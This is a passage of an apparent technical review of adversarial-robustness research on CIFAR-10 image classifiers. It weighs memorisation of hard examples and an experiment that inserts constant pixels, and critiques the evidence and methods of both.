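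On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images at budgets from 0 to 8/255. As the budget grew, prediction error rose sharply on the hard images but changed little on the easy ones. After the learning rate dropped at the hundredth pass through the data, the adversarially trained network began to fit the attacked hard images, and its robust accuracy on test images fell quickly. Lee and colleagues interpret this as memorisation.

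This agrees with Li and Li's work on networks that memorise attacked training points instead of learning a robust rule. But it mostly concerns robust accuracy and, like their result, does not explain why standard accuracy falls. The training curves also do not separate images that are hard because they are rare from images that are hard because their labels are wrong. This distinction matters for the synthetic explanations because a rare but correctly labelled image resembles an added point in minimum-norm regression, which can raise the standard error even though its label is right. The noiseless regression examples do not include wrong labels.

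Removing the 10,000 easiest images, a fifth of the training set, left the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.3% compared with 87.2%. Similarly, in the staircase problem, more copies of a stair already in the sample contribute little, but a missing stair can matter a great deal. If the same is true of images, the size of a larger training set is a poor guide to how much it would reduce the loss of standard accuracy. The comparison is not decisive, because the network may have already learned from the easy images before they were removed. In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues removed images only after 100 passes, and they may have done the same here.

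### Extra input pixels

*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse, how raising standard accuracy affects robustness. The researchers insert rows and columns of constant pixels into each CIFAR-10 image, enlarging it from 32 by 32 pixels to 160 by 160 in the main experiment. The inserted pixels never vary in training, so they are pure nuisance directions.

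With standard training, a ResNet-18 reached 95.6% accuracy on the enlarged images, compared with 90.5% on the originals. An attack on all the pixels reduced robust accuracy to zero. When Bai and colleagues reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy rose to 88.1%. They conclude that the network becomes more accurate by making its loss change steeply along the inserted directions, and that an attacker exploits this steepness.

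Even if this is right, it would not show that robustness has to reduce accuracy. In the block feature model of Tanner and colleagues, defending directions that carry no information does not lower accuracy. It should likewise be possible to remove fragility that comes only from constant pixels without lowering accuracy, for instance by resetting those pixels to their constant values.

The experiment also provides little evidence about adversarial training, because Bai and colleagues did not use it. The original network had a robust accuracy of 0.07%, so it had almost no robustness to lose. Their attack also did not take the resetting into account. An attacker who anticipated the resetting would concentrate on the original pixels, so the 88.1% does not measure the network's true robustness.

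Their variations on the experiment count against their explanation, because the networks gained the same accuracy without becoming vulnerable mainly in the inserted directions. The first layer slides a small filter across the image in steps of two, three or four pixels. When the original pixels were spaced by the same step, standard accuracy was still between 95.1% and 95.4%, but resetting the inserted pixels left robust accuracy against PGD at 0.01% or less.

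The difference may have a simple explanation. If the spacing equals the step, each weight in the filter is applied either only to original pixels or only to inserted ones. If the inserted pixels are zero, the weights applied only to them get no gradient from the data, and the penalty on weight size shrinks those weights towards zero. If the spacing and the step differ, the same weight is applied to original pixels in one position and inserted pixels in another. The network then responds to changes in the inserted pixels, even though it doesn't need them to classify an image.

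The gain in accuracy may also have an ordinary explanation. After the first layer, the enlarged image has a grid of 80 by 80 positions, compared with 16 by 16 for the original. Later layers therefore process 25 times as many positions, which could improve accuracy without changing the sharpness of the boundary. Enlarging the images by standard interpolation, with no constant pixels, would test this.
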